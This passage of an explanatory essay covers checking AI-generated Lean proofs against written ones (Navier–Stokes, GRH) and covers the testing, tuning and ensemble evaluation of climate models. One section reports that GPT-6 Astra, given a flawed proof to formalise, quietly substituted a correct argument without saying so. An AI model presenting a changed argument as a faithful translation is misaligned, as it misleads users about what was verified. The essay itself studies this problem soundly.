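The hypothesis was an easy case for this kind of audit, despite its famous difficulty. *Asking the Right Question* (2026) observes that once a proof is in Lean, people only have to verify that the formal statement expresses the intended theorem, which takes far less work than checking the proof. How much work it takes depends on the statement. People could trust 17 million unread lines because the two lines they needed to read used terms that experts already understood and had checked. Axiom's proof could pass all the same machine checks, and people would still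 have 5,600 lines to read.

A much shorter version of Alpöge's proof, with 76,000 lines, followed on November 25. Michael Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that computer checks confirmed both versions. The new one is not much longer than Gonthier's formal proof of the four-color theorem. At ten seconds a line, a person could read it in about five weeks, though following the argument would surely take longer.

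### Does a formal proof support the written one?

AI companies often publish a written proof together with the Lean code, and readers may assume that checking one checks the other. This issue arose with a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Mathematicians had wanted to know whether a smooth flow governed by these equations can "blow up", meaning its speed becomes infinite in a finite time. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof that it can. According to *From Solvers to Research* (2026), the AI agents worked for 88 hours, the written proof has 166 pages, and the Lean version took another 17 hours.

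Bastounis and colleagues argue that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one. In a simple first example, they gave GPT-6 Astra a bad proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, and asked for a Lean version. The bad proof incorrectly factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is negative at x = 0. The model returned a valid Lean proof with the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). The theorem is true and Lean had checked it, but the user's proof was still wrong.

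They then found differences between the written and Lean versions of the Navier–Stokes proof. One step starts from a smooth periodic function F of two variables and solves for another function whose rate of change in a fixed direction is F. The written proof bounds the first m derivatives of the solution using the first m + 4 derivatives of F. The closest Lean theorem uses m + 5, so its result is weaker. In another step, which helps show that two solutions are the same, the Lean proof uses a different argument and gets a different bound on the effect of pressure.

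The difference between m + 4 and m + 5 does not suggest a mistake in the written proof. Both proofs break F into waves and add up a bound for each. In the written proof, the bound for a wave of frequency k shrinks like 1/k³. In two dimensions, the number of waves with frequency near k grows in proportion to k, so together they contribute about 1/k². These contributions have a finite sum, so four extra derivatives are enough. The Lean proof uses one more than it needs, which is harmless because F has derivatives of every order.

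Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code shows the theorem to be correct, and they do not claim that the written proof is wrong. They argue that an AI that keeps revising its code until Lean accepts it does not need to preserve the original reasoning, and has a reason to depart from it if it contains an error. Someone who wants to reuse a lemma from the 166 pages should therefore check that lemma separately. Similarly, Flyspeck established the Kepler conjecture without certifying the 1998 proof.

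They also say that this kind of translation "may offer no confidence" in the original argument. That depends on how closely the two proofs match. If the Lean code follows a written step exactly, it supports that step. Learning that a theorem is true also removes one reason to doubt its written proof, although the cubic example shows how weak this support can be.

No one appears to have published a direct reply. Avigad and colleagues, writing in the same month, take a compatible view. They see "little doubt" that OpenAI's solution is correct, and they base this confidence on the formal proof because they find the written one mostly incomprehensible.

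Lei and Ren (2026) have since proved the same result in *A Simplified Proof of Finite-time Blowup of Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing*, a self-contained paper of more than a hundred pages. They keep two of OpenAI's main ideas but simplify the construction, for example by replacing an infinite series of corrections with a finite procedure. Their proof is not fully independent of OpenAI's, but specialists can examine it without settling whether OpenAI's two versions match.

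### A gap in the official problem

The Navier–Stokes result also led to a dispute about the problem itself. The Clay Mathematics Institute had offered $1 million for a solution, and the mathematician Charles Fefferman wrote the official statement in 2000. Howlett's *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* explains that one option in the statement allows an external force to act on the fluid. OpenAI's proof uses such a force, designed to cause the blowup. Most experts had been thinking of a fluid without one. Luis Silvestre of the University of Chicago told Howlett in September that the Clay problem was settled but that the most important problem was not.

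Some specialists had openly chosen the option that Howlett calls a loophole. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had spent several years developing a way to cause a blowup with an external force, and Córdoba argues that including one makes sense because all known fluids are subject to forces. However, within days of OpenAI's announcement, three mathematicians proved that its method cannot work without a highly contrived force. Lei and Ren later showed that the force can be arbitrarily small if the fluid is already moving at the start, but their proof still needs a force.

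Comparing the Lean code with Fefferman's text could not have settled this disagreement, which was about whether the problem he stated was the one mathematicians most wanted solved. Fefferman was an expert, and his statement was short and had been public for 26 years. By late November, Lei and Ren could cite an announcement by Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of a blowup with no external force, the version most experts had in mind.

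## How can a climate model be tested when no one can follow all of it?

Climate models also rely on equations for moving fluids, here air and seawater. Scientists use them to estimate, for example, how much the Earth will warm if atmospheric carbon dioxide doubles. No proof could answer that question, and the programs are too long for anyone to follow in full. Scientists therefore test the models against known solutions, physical laws and observations, because each test can expose errors that the others would miss.

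### How a climate model works

A climate model divides the atmosphere and the ocean into boxes and stores a few numbers for each box, such as its temperature and the speed of the wind or current. It calculates how those numbers change over a short time, perhaps half an hour, and repeats the calculation until the end of the simulated period. The changes follow from the conservation of mass, momentum and energy. For instance, if more heat flows into a box than out, the box warms.

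A typical box is about 100 kilometers wide, so covering the Earth's surface takes about 51,000 columns of boxes. With 50 layers, the atmosphere alone has about 2.5 million boxes. The model updates every box each half-hour of simulated time, or about 1.75 million times per century, which makes more than four trillion box updates in total.

Most clouds are much smaller than a box, so the equations for fluid flow can't produce them. Scientists use parameterizations, formulas that estimate the combined effect of small processes from the numbers the model has. One common formula estimates cloud cover from the relative humidity H. The cover is zero up to some threshold T, and above that it is 1 − √((1 − H)/(1 − T)). With a threshold of 80 percent and a humidity of 95 percent, the fraction under the square root is 0.05/0.2, or a quarter, so clouds cover half the box. The formula roughly summarizes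 how clouds behave, but the 80 percent threshold doesn't follow from any law of physics.

Smaller boxes would reduce the need for such formulas. But halving their width requires four times as many columns and time steps about half as long, so the work grows about eightfold. Shrinking them from 100 kilometers wide to one would multiply the work by about a million. The Exascale Computing Project's *E3SM-MMF Addresses a Significant Source of Uncertainty in Climate Projection Models* explains that researchers run models fine enough to resolve clouds, but not for decades of simulated time. For runs of several centuries, they accept coarser results.

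A climate model usually has separate programs for the atmosphere, ocean, land and sea ice, and a program called a coupler passes heat, water and other quantities between them about once an hour. *Mind the hubris* (2022) puts the average global model at 500,000 lines of code. *The software architecture of climate models* (Alexander and Easterbrook, 2015) compared eight models and found that the longest had about 20 times as much code as the shortest. Hundreds of people have worked on the US Department of Energy's model, according to *Writing a complex atmosphere model, for a complex group of people* (Bertagna and Donahue, 2025).

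Most of a climate model's code may be in its less certain parts. *Neural General Circulation Models for Weather and Climate* (2023) counts the lines in the atmospheric part of a US weather model, which has the same basic design. About 42,000 lines calculate the large-scale flow, and about 334,000 handle the rest of the physics, including the parameterizations.

A proof could in principle show that a program solves its equations to within a stated error, but not that the equations describe the Earth, and the parameterizations are approximations by design. Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz argue in *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences* (1994) that natural systems are open, so a model of one always depends on incomplete data and on assumptions that may not hold. A theorem follows from a fixed list of axioms, but nobody can list everything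 that might affect the climate, such as the volcanoes that will erupt this century.

### Testing the code

Easterbrook, in *Models, Data, and Wisdom*, lists the tests for ICON, a model developed in Germany. The simplest tests use situations with a known solution, such as the flow of a shallow layer of water. A wrong answer exposes a mistake in the equations for the flow or in the method of solving them. These tests leave out clouds, so passing them doesn't show that the model handles clouds correctly.

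Other tests compare two runs that should agree to the last bit. In one, scientists stop a run halfway, restart it from the saved data and compare the result with an uninterrupted run. A difference may mean the program failed to save something it needed. In another, they compare a run on many processors with a run on one, which can expose mistakes in how the processors exchange data. Neither test can detect a wrong formula, because both runs would use it.

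Developers can also check the units. Easterbrook recalls that NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter spacecraft in 1999 because someone failed to convert imperial units to metric. *Property Testing for Ocean Models. Can We Specify It?* (2025) describes how the developers of the ocean model MOM6 wrote physical units into their code so they could test whether the terms were consistent. For example, if a line adds a speed to a distance, changing the unit of time will change the answer.

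Modelers can use conservation laws to test a model without knowing the right answer in advance. The heat that leaves the ocean must equal the heat that the atmosphere and sea ice receive from it, and rainfall can't exceed the water available to supply it. *Climate Models for Guiding Action*, by Winsberg, Morrison and Harvard, describes a cloud scheme that sometimes produced more precipitation than the model had water for. Even small leaks of heat or water matter over a long run. Doubling carbon dioxide initially traps only about four watts per square meter, so a leak of one watt per square meter would be a serious error. But a model can conserve heat perfectly and still move it to the wrong place.

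Bit-for-bit tests stop working when scientists change the compiler or the computer, because tiny differences in rounding grow until the simulated weather is completely different. Scientists then run the accepted version many times with slightly different starting conditions and check whether the new results fall within the spread of those runs. This can show that the new compiler or computer has changed the simulated climate, but it can't detect mistakes that were already in the accepted version.

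Formal methods can cover more cases, but so far only for small pieces of a model. Altuntas, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Specification and Verification for Climate Modeling*, examined a scheme for mixing in the upper ocean. The scheme calculates a number that sets the strength of the mixing and should always be positive, since a negative value would make the water unmix. They wrote a simplified version about 70 lines long and gave it to a program that works with symbols instead of particular values. In less than a second, the program found a way for the number to become negative. After a correction, it found no problem in runs of up to three rounds. An earlier study had found the same defect and proved that a repair works for any number of rounds. Neither result shows that the formula describes real seawater.

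### Counting the bugs

In *Assessing climate model software quality* (2012), Pipitone and Easterbrook counted the bugs that developers had fixed in two global climate models and an ocean model. Around the time of a release, the median was between 0.5 and 1.2 fixes per thousand lines of code. By the same measure, the Apache web server had 3.6 and a widely used graphics package had 1.2. Published rates for other software ranged from 0.8 to 30.

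These low numbers might mean that the code is good, since climate scientists write and use the models themselves and colleagues examine each change closely. But *Low defect density implies climate code less, not more, reliable* (2012) replies that a project can also have few known defects because people haven't looked very hard for them. Pipitone and Easterbrook had already acknowledged that the count depends on how much people test and what they bother to report. The count seems to be better evidence of how developers work than of how many bugs remain.

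Some bugs are also hard to notice. Because a model's equations are approximate, its output will differ from the observations even if the code is perfect. A bug with a smaller effect can be masked by that difference. One modeler told Pipitone and Easterbrook that the climate system is "tolerant to the inclusion of bugs" because it has many ways of moving energy around. If so, many bugs may be harmless, but testing will also tend to miss them.

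*Mind the hubris* gives a more pessimistic estimate. Suppose there are 10 errors per thousand lines, only half the code runs, and a tenth of the errors in that half affect the results without anyone noticing. A model with 20,000 lines would then contain ten such errors, and a model of average length would contain 250. The rates are guesses, and an error can change a result without making it useless. Still, a large climate model very likely has some undetected bugs, so it needs tests that compare its behavior with the real climate.

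### Testing the parts and the present climate

Scientists can run some components alone. If they drive an ocean model with measured winds, errors in the currents can't come from a faulty atmosphere model. Such tests can expose a bad parameterization, but they miss mistakes in how the components interact. These interactions can be artificial. Alexander and Easterbrook describe an American model in which all heat passing between the ocean and the air goes through the sea-ice component, even in the tropics. This is convenient because the ocean and the sea ice share a grid.

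The next step is to run the whole model and compare its average temperatures, rainfall and winds with those of the present climate. This can reveal errors that tests of the individual components missed, such as a band of tropical rain in the wrong place. The comparison covers thousands of places and all the seasons, so a model is unlikely to do well everywhere by luck. But a good match doesn't show how the model will respond to more carbon dioxide, and it may be partly due to tuning.

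### Tuning

Tuning means adjusting uncertain parameters until the model's output matches observations. One common target is the difference between the sunlight the Earth absorbs and the heat it sends back to space. Satellites measure both, and a model that gets the difference wrong will slowly warm or cool without a real cause. Winsberg and colleagues say that models often get it wrong, and that scientists correct this mainly by adjusting cloud parameters.

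The cloud formula above shows how this can hide a mistake. Suppose the real clouds follow the formula with a threshold of 80 percent, so they cover half the sky at a humidity of 95 percent. A model uses the same formula, but its clouds are 20 percent too bright, so they reflect too much sunlight. Its developers don't know the cause, but they find that raising the threshold to 85 percent helps. The clouds now cover 42 percent of the sky and reflect almost exactly the right amount.

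Suppose the climate changes and humidity falls to 90 percent. Real clouds would then cover 29 percent of the sky, but the model's clouds would cover only 18 percent. Although the model's clouds are brighter, they would reflect a quarter less sunlight overall than the real ones. The model therefore predicts too much warming, even though it matched the present climate almost perfectly.

A match to data used in tuning is weak evidence for a climate model because the developers would have kept adjusting the model until it matched, whether or not its clouds were right. It is still some evidence, since some models can't match the data at any plausible setting. A match to measurements that nobody tuned for is more informative because a few parameters can't be adjusted to fit every region and season at once.

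One remedy is to tune a model on half the data and test it on the rest. Oreskes and colleagues found that hydrology models almost always needed more adjustment during the test, which turned it into more tuning. They called the resulting agreement with the data "forced empirical adequacy".

### Hindcasts

In a hindcast, scientists run the model over a past period and compare the results with observations. For the twentieth century, they supply the known changes in greenhouse gases, sunlight, volcanic eruptions and pollution. This tests how the model responds to gradual change, which comparison with the present climate does not. ICON's tests also include hindcasts of the preindustrial climate and of the more distant past, when some changes were much larger but the evidence is less direct.

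A model can match past warming because two of its errors cancel. Suppose greenhouse gases have so far added three units of heating, haze from pollution has removed one, and each remaining unit warms the Earth by 0.5°C. The total warming is 1°C. A model that warms by 0.8°C per unit gives the same total if it assumes that haze has removed 1.75 units. If greenhouse heating later doubles and the haze clears, the total warming will be 3°C, but the model will predict 4.8°C. Scientists can reduce this risk by measuring the haze separately or by checking the model in regions with little pollution.

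Developers also know the temperature record before they start, and this may influence their choices even if they never tune the model to it directly. A mismatch can also come from errors in the record rather than in the model. Easterbrook mentions a sudden drop in the global temperature record in the 1940s, which came largely from changes in how ships measured sea temperature.

### The Pinatubo eruption

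In June 1991, Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines erupted and sent more than 15 million tons of sulfur dioxide into the upper atmosphere. The gas formed a haze that reflected sunlight for about two years. Early in 1992, before the cooling had peaked, James Hansen and colleagues at NASA published a forecast from their climate model. They expected the Earth to cool by about half a degree Celsius by the end of that year and then recover. The measured cooling was close to the forecast.

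Nobody could have tuned the model to temperatures that hadn't occurred yet. The forecast could have failed if the model's estimates of how much sunlight the haze would block or how quickly the surface would respond had been far off.

The eruption later provided a more specific test. Cooler air holds less water vapor, and since water vapor traps heat, losing some of it cools the Earth further. In 2002 Brian Soden and colleagues ran a model with and without this feedback. Only the run with the feedback cooled as much as the measurements showed. The same feedback amplifies warming from carbon dioxide, so the result was good evidence about a process that matters for projections.

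The Pinatubo eruption was still only one event, and its two years of cooling were too short to test how models represent the deep ocean or the ice sheets. Its haze also blocked sunlight, whereas greenhouse gases trap heat. For models built since then, Pinatubo is another hindcast, because their developers already know what happened.

### Why errors are hard to trace

A failed test shows that something is wrong, but it often doesn't show what. The Community Earth System Model has more than 1.5 million lines of code. *Making root cause analysis feasible for large code bases* (Milroy, Baker and colleagues, 2018) reports that when the model gave statistically different results on two supercomputers, many scientists and engineers took several months to find the cause. The paper describes a way to narrow such searches by removing code that a run doesn't use, which leaves about 660,000 lines, and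 then mapping which variables affect which others.

In that case the scientists had a correct run for comparison. They have no such reference when a model disagrees with observations, and several components may contribute to the error. Alexander and Easterbrook borrow a term from the philosophers Johannes Lenhard and Eric Winsberg, who call design decisions in these models "generatively entrenched". Each decision has shaped later ones, so it is hard to judge any of them alone. For example, developers may have tuned an atmosphere model to make up for errors in an old ocean model. If they install a better ocean model, the overall results can get worse, and they might wrongly conclude that the new ocean model is at fault.

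This makes it risky to credit or blame one component for the whole model's performance, but some results are less doubtful than others. Some tests, such as Soden's, isolate a single process, and some conclusions have support from outside the models. In 1895 Svante Arrhenius used a much simpler calculation to estimate that doubling carbon dioxide would warm the Earth by 5.7°C. His estimate was well above the current best estimate of about 3°C, but his reason for expecting warming doesn't depend on cloud parameters. The case for broad, long-term warming is therefore stronger than the case for a model's estimate of how often a rare storm will strike a particular region.

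### Can a climate model be validated?

By the early 1990s, scientists and government agencies often described models as "verified" or "validated". The US Department of Energy, which had to judge whether a nuclear waste site would be safe, defined validation as determining that a model "indeed reflects the behavior of the real world". Oreskes and colleagues argued that nobody can establish this for a model of a natural system.

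Oreskes and colleagues compared the usual reasoning, that a model is correct because it matches observations, to a logical fallacy. Suppose someone says, "If it rains tomorrow, I will stay home." Finding that person at home the next day doesn't prove that it is raining, because there are other reasons to stay in. Similarly, a bad model might match the observations because its errors cancel. Even a model that has matched everything so far may have a small error that grows over a longer period. The researchers therefore preferred to say that observations can *confirm* a model, meaning that they support it to some degree.

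Part of the dispute was about words. Rykiel (1996) found that some ecologists considered validation essential while others considered it impossible. Software engineers use "verification" to mean only checking a program against its specification. Babuška and Oden (2006), in *The Reliability of Computer Predictions*, think people can do this with high confidence and that validation is the main bottleneck.

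The logical point is correct, but it applies to every scientific theory, including those that predict eclipses. Oreskes and colleagues accept this and add that a model is more likely to be sound the more observations it matches and the more varied those observations are. So their argument rules out certainty but doesn't settle how far to trust a particular model.

Wendy Parker (2020), in *Model Evaluation*, thinks scientists should test whether a climate model is adequate for a stated purpose, rather than try to confirm the model itself. They know that the model is false in many details, and if they say that observations have confirmed it, people may trust it for things nobody has tested. In her main definition, a model is adequate if people who use it in a given way and in given circumstances are very likely to achieve the purpose. A model that treats the ocean as a still slab of water may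 be adequate for some studies of the atmosphere, but it can't show how ocean currents will change.

Parker's standard also affects which tests matter. Forecasters can test a storm model directly by comparing many of its forecasts with what happened. Climate scientists can't do this for projections of warming by 2100 under several emissions paths, because at most one of those paths will occur. They have to rely on indirect tests, such as hindcasts and the response to the Pinatubo eruption, and judge how similar those cases are to the one they care about. Parker concedes that this judgment can be difficult.

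The philosopher Joel Katzav objects that the standard is too demanding for climate models, because scientists often can't tell whether a model will predict long-term change to within a given margin. He would use models to identify real possibilities, roughly, outcomes we have no good reason to rule out. Parker replies that identifying possibilities is also a purpose, and a model may be adequate for it. Her reply preserves the framework, but it doesn't help an official who needs to know how likely a flood is.

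Winsberg and colleagues show why a model's purpose matters. Some models include fictional features that help the simulation work, such as wetlands along coasts that have none, which make it easier to join land boxes to ocean boxes. Others represent the Great Lakes as a flat surface or as pieces of ocean. This hardly affects an estimate of global warming, but it can spoil a projection of rainfall in Michigan. A local planner would not see this problem in a detailed map of the output.

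### Models with learned components

Some newer models replace parameterizations, or the whole simulation, with neural networks trained on data. *Neural General Circulation Models for Weather and Climate* combines equations for the large-scale flow with a network that replaces the parameterizations. The paper also counts 5,417 lines of core code in GraphCast, Google DeepMind's weather model, which uses a network for the entire forecast. A person could read that code in a few days, but GraphCast also depends on tens of millions of learned numbers, called weights, and reading those would explain almost nothing about how it produces its forecasts.

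Training a neural network resembles tuning with millions of parameters, so a match to the training data is very weak evidence. Developers can also test the network on years left out of its training. This works for weather forecasts because next week's weather will probably resemble something in the data, but the climate of 2100 may not. A network may also fail to conserve energy or water unless its designers build this in, so conservation tests matter more. Altuntas and colleagues warn that machine learning makes it harder to track how the parts of a model depend on one another and to handle unusual cases.

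*Language-model agents map and edit the weights of climate emulators* (2026) describes AI agents that tried to find which weights in such networks were responsible for particular behaviors, and to change those weights. Predictions were registered in advance, and 29 of the 41 on the scale of a year failed. Only 4 of 12 checks on the first simulated day met their fixed thresholds. Tracing errors thus remains hard even when a program can examine and alter every weight. Inspecting the code and the inputs revealed two other problems, both outside the weights. One was in a routine for calculating solar time, and the other was a difference between two releases of a model's output.

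## What do past projections and agreement between models show?

Scientists have published projections of long-term warming since 1970, and many are now old enough to compare with observations, as was done with the Pinatubo forecast. Projections for 2100 can't be tested this way yet, so people often point instead to the agreement among dozens of models. The strength of that evidence depends on whether the models make the same mistakes.

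### Seventeen old projections

*Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) examines models published between 1970 and 2007. It covers 14 early projections from 11 papers, plus the main projections from the first three reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. Its main count excludes the IPCC's 2007 projection because ten years of data were too few to judge it.

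Researchers compared each of 17 past climate projections with five temperature records. Each comparison ran from the year the projection was published to 2017, or to the projection's last year if that was earlier. A projection passed if the 95 percent range for the difference between projected and observed warming included zero. Ten passed, four had too much warming and three had too little.

The team also gave each projection a skill score, on which 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than predicting no change. The average score was 0.69. No change was a plausible prediction in the early 1970s, when scientists thought the world had been cooling for decades.

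The 17 projections were not independent tests. Three came from one model, which James Hansen's group ran in 1988 with three assumptions about emissions. All 17 also cover overlapping parts of the same temperature record, so a few unusually warm or cool years could affect many of the results.

### Correcting for emissions

A climate projection depends on an assumed path of greenhouse gases, pollution and other influences. Scientists express the combined effect of these influences as a forcing, the extra heat they add, measured in watts per square meter. Climate modelers can't be expected to foresee economic growth or new environmental laws, so a projection may be wrong because of its assumed emissions even if its physics is right.

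Hausfather and colleagues therefore also compared the warming per unit of forcing. They divided the warming by the increase in human-caused forcing and multiplied the result by 3.7 watts, the forcing from a doubling of carbon dioxide. Suppose a model projected 0.9°C of warming from 2 watts of forcing, but the actual forcing was 1.5 watts and the Earth warmed by 0.68°C. The projected warming was about a third too high, but the projection and the observations both give about 1.7°C per doubling.

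By this measure, 14 of the 17 projections passed. Five that had failed the direct comparison now passed, including one by the economist William Nordhaus from 1977. But J. M. Mitchell's projection from 1970, which had passed, now failed. Like several others of its time, it left out the heat that the ocean absorbs, which made the model warm too much for a given forcing. It also left out every greenhouse gas except carbon dioxide, which made the forcing too small and had roughly canceled the first error in the direct comparison.

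The correction is legitimate because it tests the model's physics, and the team applied the same formula to every projection. It can also expose a projection that was right by luck, as Mitchell's case shows. But the test is narrower because it leaves out errors in predicting emissions, and someone planning a sea wall in 1988 needed to know the actual temperature, which depended on future emissions too.

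Comparing warming per unit of forcing also makes the test easier to pass in one respect, because past forcing is uncertain and this widens the range of results that count as a match. Hansen's middle scenario from 1988 had 54 percent too much warming, while its forcing grew 27 percent too fast. By the central estimates, the model still warmed about 21 percent too much per unit of forcing (1.54 / 1.27 = 1.21), which was close enough to pass. The scenario's warming has since moved closer to observations even without adjusting for forcing. RealClimate's *Model-Observation Comparisons*, which has data through 2025, gives a trend since 1984 of 0.29°C per decade for this scenario and 0.23°C for the observations.

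The formula also assumes that warming keeps pace with forcing. In Hansen's lowest scenario, forcing stopped rising around 2000, but the ocean would have kept warming for years afterward. The projection for this scenario failed the corrected test, though the same model passed under the other two. The failure probably reflects a limit of the formula more than a fault in the model.

### What the temperature record leaves untested

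All these comparisons concern only the average temperature of the Earth's surface. Many of the 1970s models were too simple to calculate much else, so their success can't be evidence about regional rainfall. The climate scientist Andrew Dessler credits models with an "admirable track record" on global average temperature but treats regional and seasonal change as a separate question.

Global temperature depends mainly on how much heat the Earth gains and loses, and moving heat from one place to another changes it fairly little. Regional rainfall, however, depends on where the winds carry moisture. Suppose that at the edge of a tropical rain belt, annual rainfall drops from 1,000 millimeters to 400 over a distance of 300 kilometers. A model that places the belt 100 kilometers too far north, the width of a typical grid box, will be wrong by 200 millimeters for a town in that zone, though its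 global total could still be exactly right. If two models shift the belt in opposite directions, they might even disagree about whether the town will get wetter or drier.

Models that match surface temperature well don't necessarily match other global quantities either. In *State of the climate* (November 2026), Hausfather reports that the Earth's energy imbalance (heat absorbed minus heat sent back to space) rose from around 0.5 watts per square meter in the 2000s to around 1.25 over the past decade. According to EngineerIT's *Climate change could be more severe than previously predicted*, the imbalance is now almost double what climate models predicted. The models may have the wrong pattern of ocean temperatures or misjudge the effects of haze.

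Warming beyond the range observed so far is harder still to test. Suppose that in one model, each watt of forcing adds 0.6°C. In another, a feedback grows stronger as the Earth warms, so the warming is 0.5°C per watt plus 0.04°C times the square of the forcing. At 2.5 watts, both models give 1.5°C. Below that, they never differ by more than about 0.06°C, which natural ups and downs in temperature could easily hide. But at 6 watts, the first model gives 3.6°C and the second 4.4°C.

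Even a perfect record up to 1.5°C of warming would not be enough to choose which of these models to use for the end of the century. Hindcasts of the distant past can help, though the evidence used to check them is less direct.

### When many models agree

Scientists often study conditions that nobody has observed by using an ensemble, a set of models or runs whose results they compare or combine. The argument from robustness is that if models with different assumptions agree on a result, the result probably doesn't depend on any one of those assumptions. The biologist Richard Levins wrote in 1966 that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". The strength of the argument depends on how independent the models are.

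Suppose the errors of n models each average zero and have the same variance, s², which is the average squared error. Let r be the correlation between the errors of any two models. If r is 0, knowing one model's error doesn't help predict another's, and if r is 1, all the errors are identical.

The variance of the sum of the errors contains n terms of s², one for each model, and n(n − 1) terms of rs², one for each ordered pair. To get the variance of the average error, we divide by n²:

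s² × (1 + (n − 1)r)/n

Averaging 30 models with uncorrelated errors reduces the variance to a thirtieth of a single model's. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the variance falls only to 15.5/30, or about 0.52, of a single model's, so the 30 models are about as useful as two independent ones. Adding more hardly helps, since even a thousand would leave the variance just above 0.5.

The spread of the results doesn't reveal this problem, because a shared error moves all the models in the same direction. Suppose each of 30 models is typically wrong by 1°C and the correlation is again 0.5. The models will typically differ from their average by about 0.7°C. Someone who assumes they are independent will divide this by the square root of 30 and conclude that the average is accurate to about 0.13°C. Its typical error is 0.72°C, more than five times as large. The two searches for a projective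 plane also agreed, even though their counts were wrong.

Averaging climate models works well for reducing natural variability, but it doesn't remove mistakes the models share. Each run has its own simulated weather, so its warm and cool years come at different times from those in other runs. Mann, Steinman and colleagues (2026), in *2024 global temperature record is consistent with model-predicted warming*, estimate that if these variations are typically 0.1°C in one run, averaging 44 models reduces them to about 0.015°C.

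### Models with common ancestors

Climate models are far from independent of one another. Knutti, Masson and Gettelman (2013), in *Climate Model Genealogy*, found that most models in the generation they studied were closely tied to their predecessors, and that some groups also exchanged ideas and code. Kuma, Bender and Jönsson (2023) traced the history of the atmospheric code in 167 models and sorted them into 12 main families. Models in the same family often respond to warming in similar ways.

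Pennell and Reichler (2011) estimated that a set of 24 models was equivalent to between 7.5 and 9 independent ones. By the formula above, a correlation of only about 0.09 is enough to reduce 24 models to the equivalent of eight, so even a weak correlation matters when there are many models.

An ordinary average gives a large family of related climate models more influence than a small one, whether or not its physics is better. For example, two closely related British models in the most recent international comparison both project more than 5°C of long-term warming if carbon dioxide doubles. Counting them as separate findings gives extra weight to any assumptions they share.

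Models with code written from scratch would still not be fully independent, because developers read the same papers, tune their models to many of the same observations and have to approximate clouds too small for the models' grid boxes. This may be why models from different groups all underestimated the energy imbalance. Satellite measurements exposed that error, which could not have been found by comparing the models with one another.

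However, shared code is not always a weakness. The correlation in the formula is between the models' errors, and two models can share a lot of code without having the same errors. For example, if every model conserves energy because every group uses the same correct equation, that is a good reason for them to agree.

### The models that ran too hot

Modeling groups run a common set of experiments for the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project, or CMIP. Scientists use the results to compare the models' climate sensitivity, the long-term warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. Mann and colleagues give an average of about 3.3°C for the fifth generation of models, CMIP5. The average rose to about 3.8°C in CMIP6, which groups ran around 2020, and the highest value rose from 4.7°C to 5.6°C.

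Scientists became suspicious partly because the models with the highest sensitivity had also warmed too quickly over recent decades. Hausfather's *Comparing climate models with observations* (Skeptical Science, 2025) finds that the CMIP6 average has warmed around 25 percent faster than the Earth since 1970. The CMIP5 average warmed about 10 percent too fast, and the generation before that was close to the observations.

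*Emergent constraints on climate sensitivity and recent record-breaking warm years* (Boardman, Clarke and colleagues, 2026) explains how researchers use past warming to estimate future warming. They use the transient climate response, which is how much the Earth has warmed by the time carbon dioxide, rising by 1 percent a year, has doubled after about 70 years. The transient response is smaller than the long-term sensitivity because the deep ocean is still warming at that point.

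Models that warmed faster in the recent past tend to have a larger transient response, so researchers fit a line through all the models' results. Suppose models that warmed by 0.2°C per decade have a response of about 1.8°C, and those that warmed by 0.3°C per decade have a response of about 2.6°C. An observed rate of 0.2°C per decade would then suggest a response of about 1.8°C and be evidence against the models that warmed faster.

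Past warming alone can't show how sensitive the climate is, because strong cooling from haze can hide a high sensitivity. For its 2021 assessment, the IPCC also used evidence about individual processes, such as how clouds respond to warming, and about climates of the distant past. Each kind of evidence has weaknesses, but they don't share all of them. For example, an error in modern pollution data would not affect an estimate based on an ancient climate.

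The IPCC concluded that the long-term sensitivity is very likely between 2°C and 5°C, and the transient response between 1.2°C and 2.4°C. In earlier assessments it had averaged the models, but this time it combined a simple energy-balance model, set to the assessed sensitivity, with projections that researchers had adjusted to fit past warming. The result was close to the CMIP5 projections. In *Climate simulations* (2022), Hausfather, Marvel and colleagues urged other researchers to weigh models against outside evidence too.

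The CMIP6 results differed so much that some models had to be wrong, but comparing the models with each other could not identify which ones. More models were above the IPCC's range than below it, so a simple average would have moved the projections toward the hot models. Measurements and evidence from ancient climates gave scientists a reason to discount the hot models, however many there were.

Many researchers now use a simpler filter, keeping only models with a transient response between 1.4°C and 2.2°C. When Mann and colleagues apply this kind of screening, their set shrinks from 44 models to 23. RealClimate's charts show that the remaining models match past warming better, but this is weak evidence that they are right. Scientists had used past warming to help choose the range, so some of the improvement came from the selection itself.

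### The record warmth since 2023

The three warmest years measured by then were 2023 to 2025, and some people asked whether the hot models had been right after all. In *State of the climate* (January 2026), Hausfather compared those years with two sets of projections. The average of all the CMIP6 models was slightly below the observed temperature in 2024 and almost equal to it in 2025. The IPCC's central projection was too low in all three years, although the observations generally stayed within its range.

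How well climate models match observed warming depends on the period compared. Hausfather's comparison on Skeptical Science found that the full set of CMIP6 models warmed too fast from 1970 but was about right for trends starting in the mid-2000s. Older generations of models matched observations better over the long period and worse over the short one. The Earth has warmed by about 0.4°C per decade over the past 15 years, but that period began with a strong La Niña, which temporarily cools the Earth, and ended soon after an El Niño, which warms it, so Hausfather puts the human-caused rate nearer 0.27°C per decade. Warming seemed to slow from 1998 to 2012, but much of the resulting gap between models and observations later disappeared.

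Models had also projected that warming would accelerate somewhat. Lenssen (2026), in *How robust is our accelerometer?*, found that the screened CMIP6 models simulated an average warming of 0.18°C per decade from 2000 to 2012 and 0.30°C per decade from 2013 to 2025. One reason for a speedup is that countries have been cutting pollution that reflects sunlight while greenhouse gases have kept rising.

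Mann and colleagues estimated how unusual the record 2024 temperature was. They scaled the average warming in the models to fit observations from 1880 to 2022, treated the remaining differences as natural variability, and generated 40,000 possible temperature histories. The temperature reached the 2024 level in about 12 percent of them, which makes it roughly a one-in-eight-year event. Removing the hot models made little difference.

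This is good evidence that one record year doesn't contradict the models, but the test is lenient. Scaling removes part of any error in the models' overall sensitivity. Any other model error becomes part of the "natural variability", which can make a record seem less surprising. Mann and colleagues acknowledge that some of the mismatches may come from model errors.

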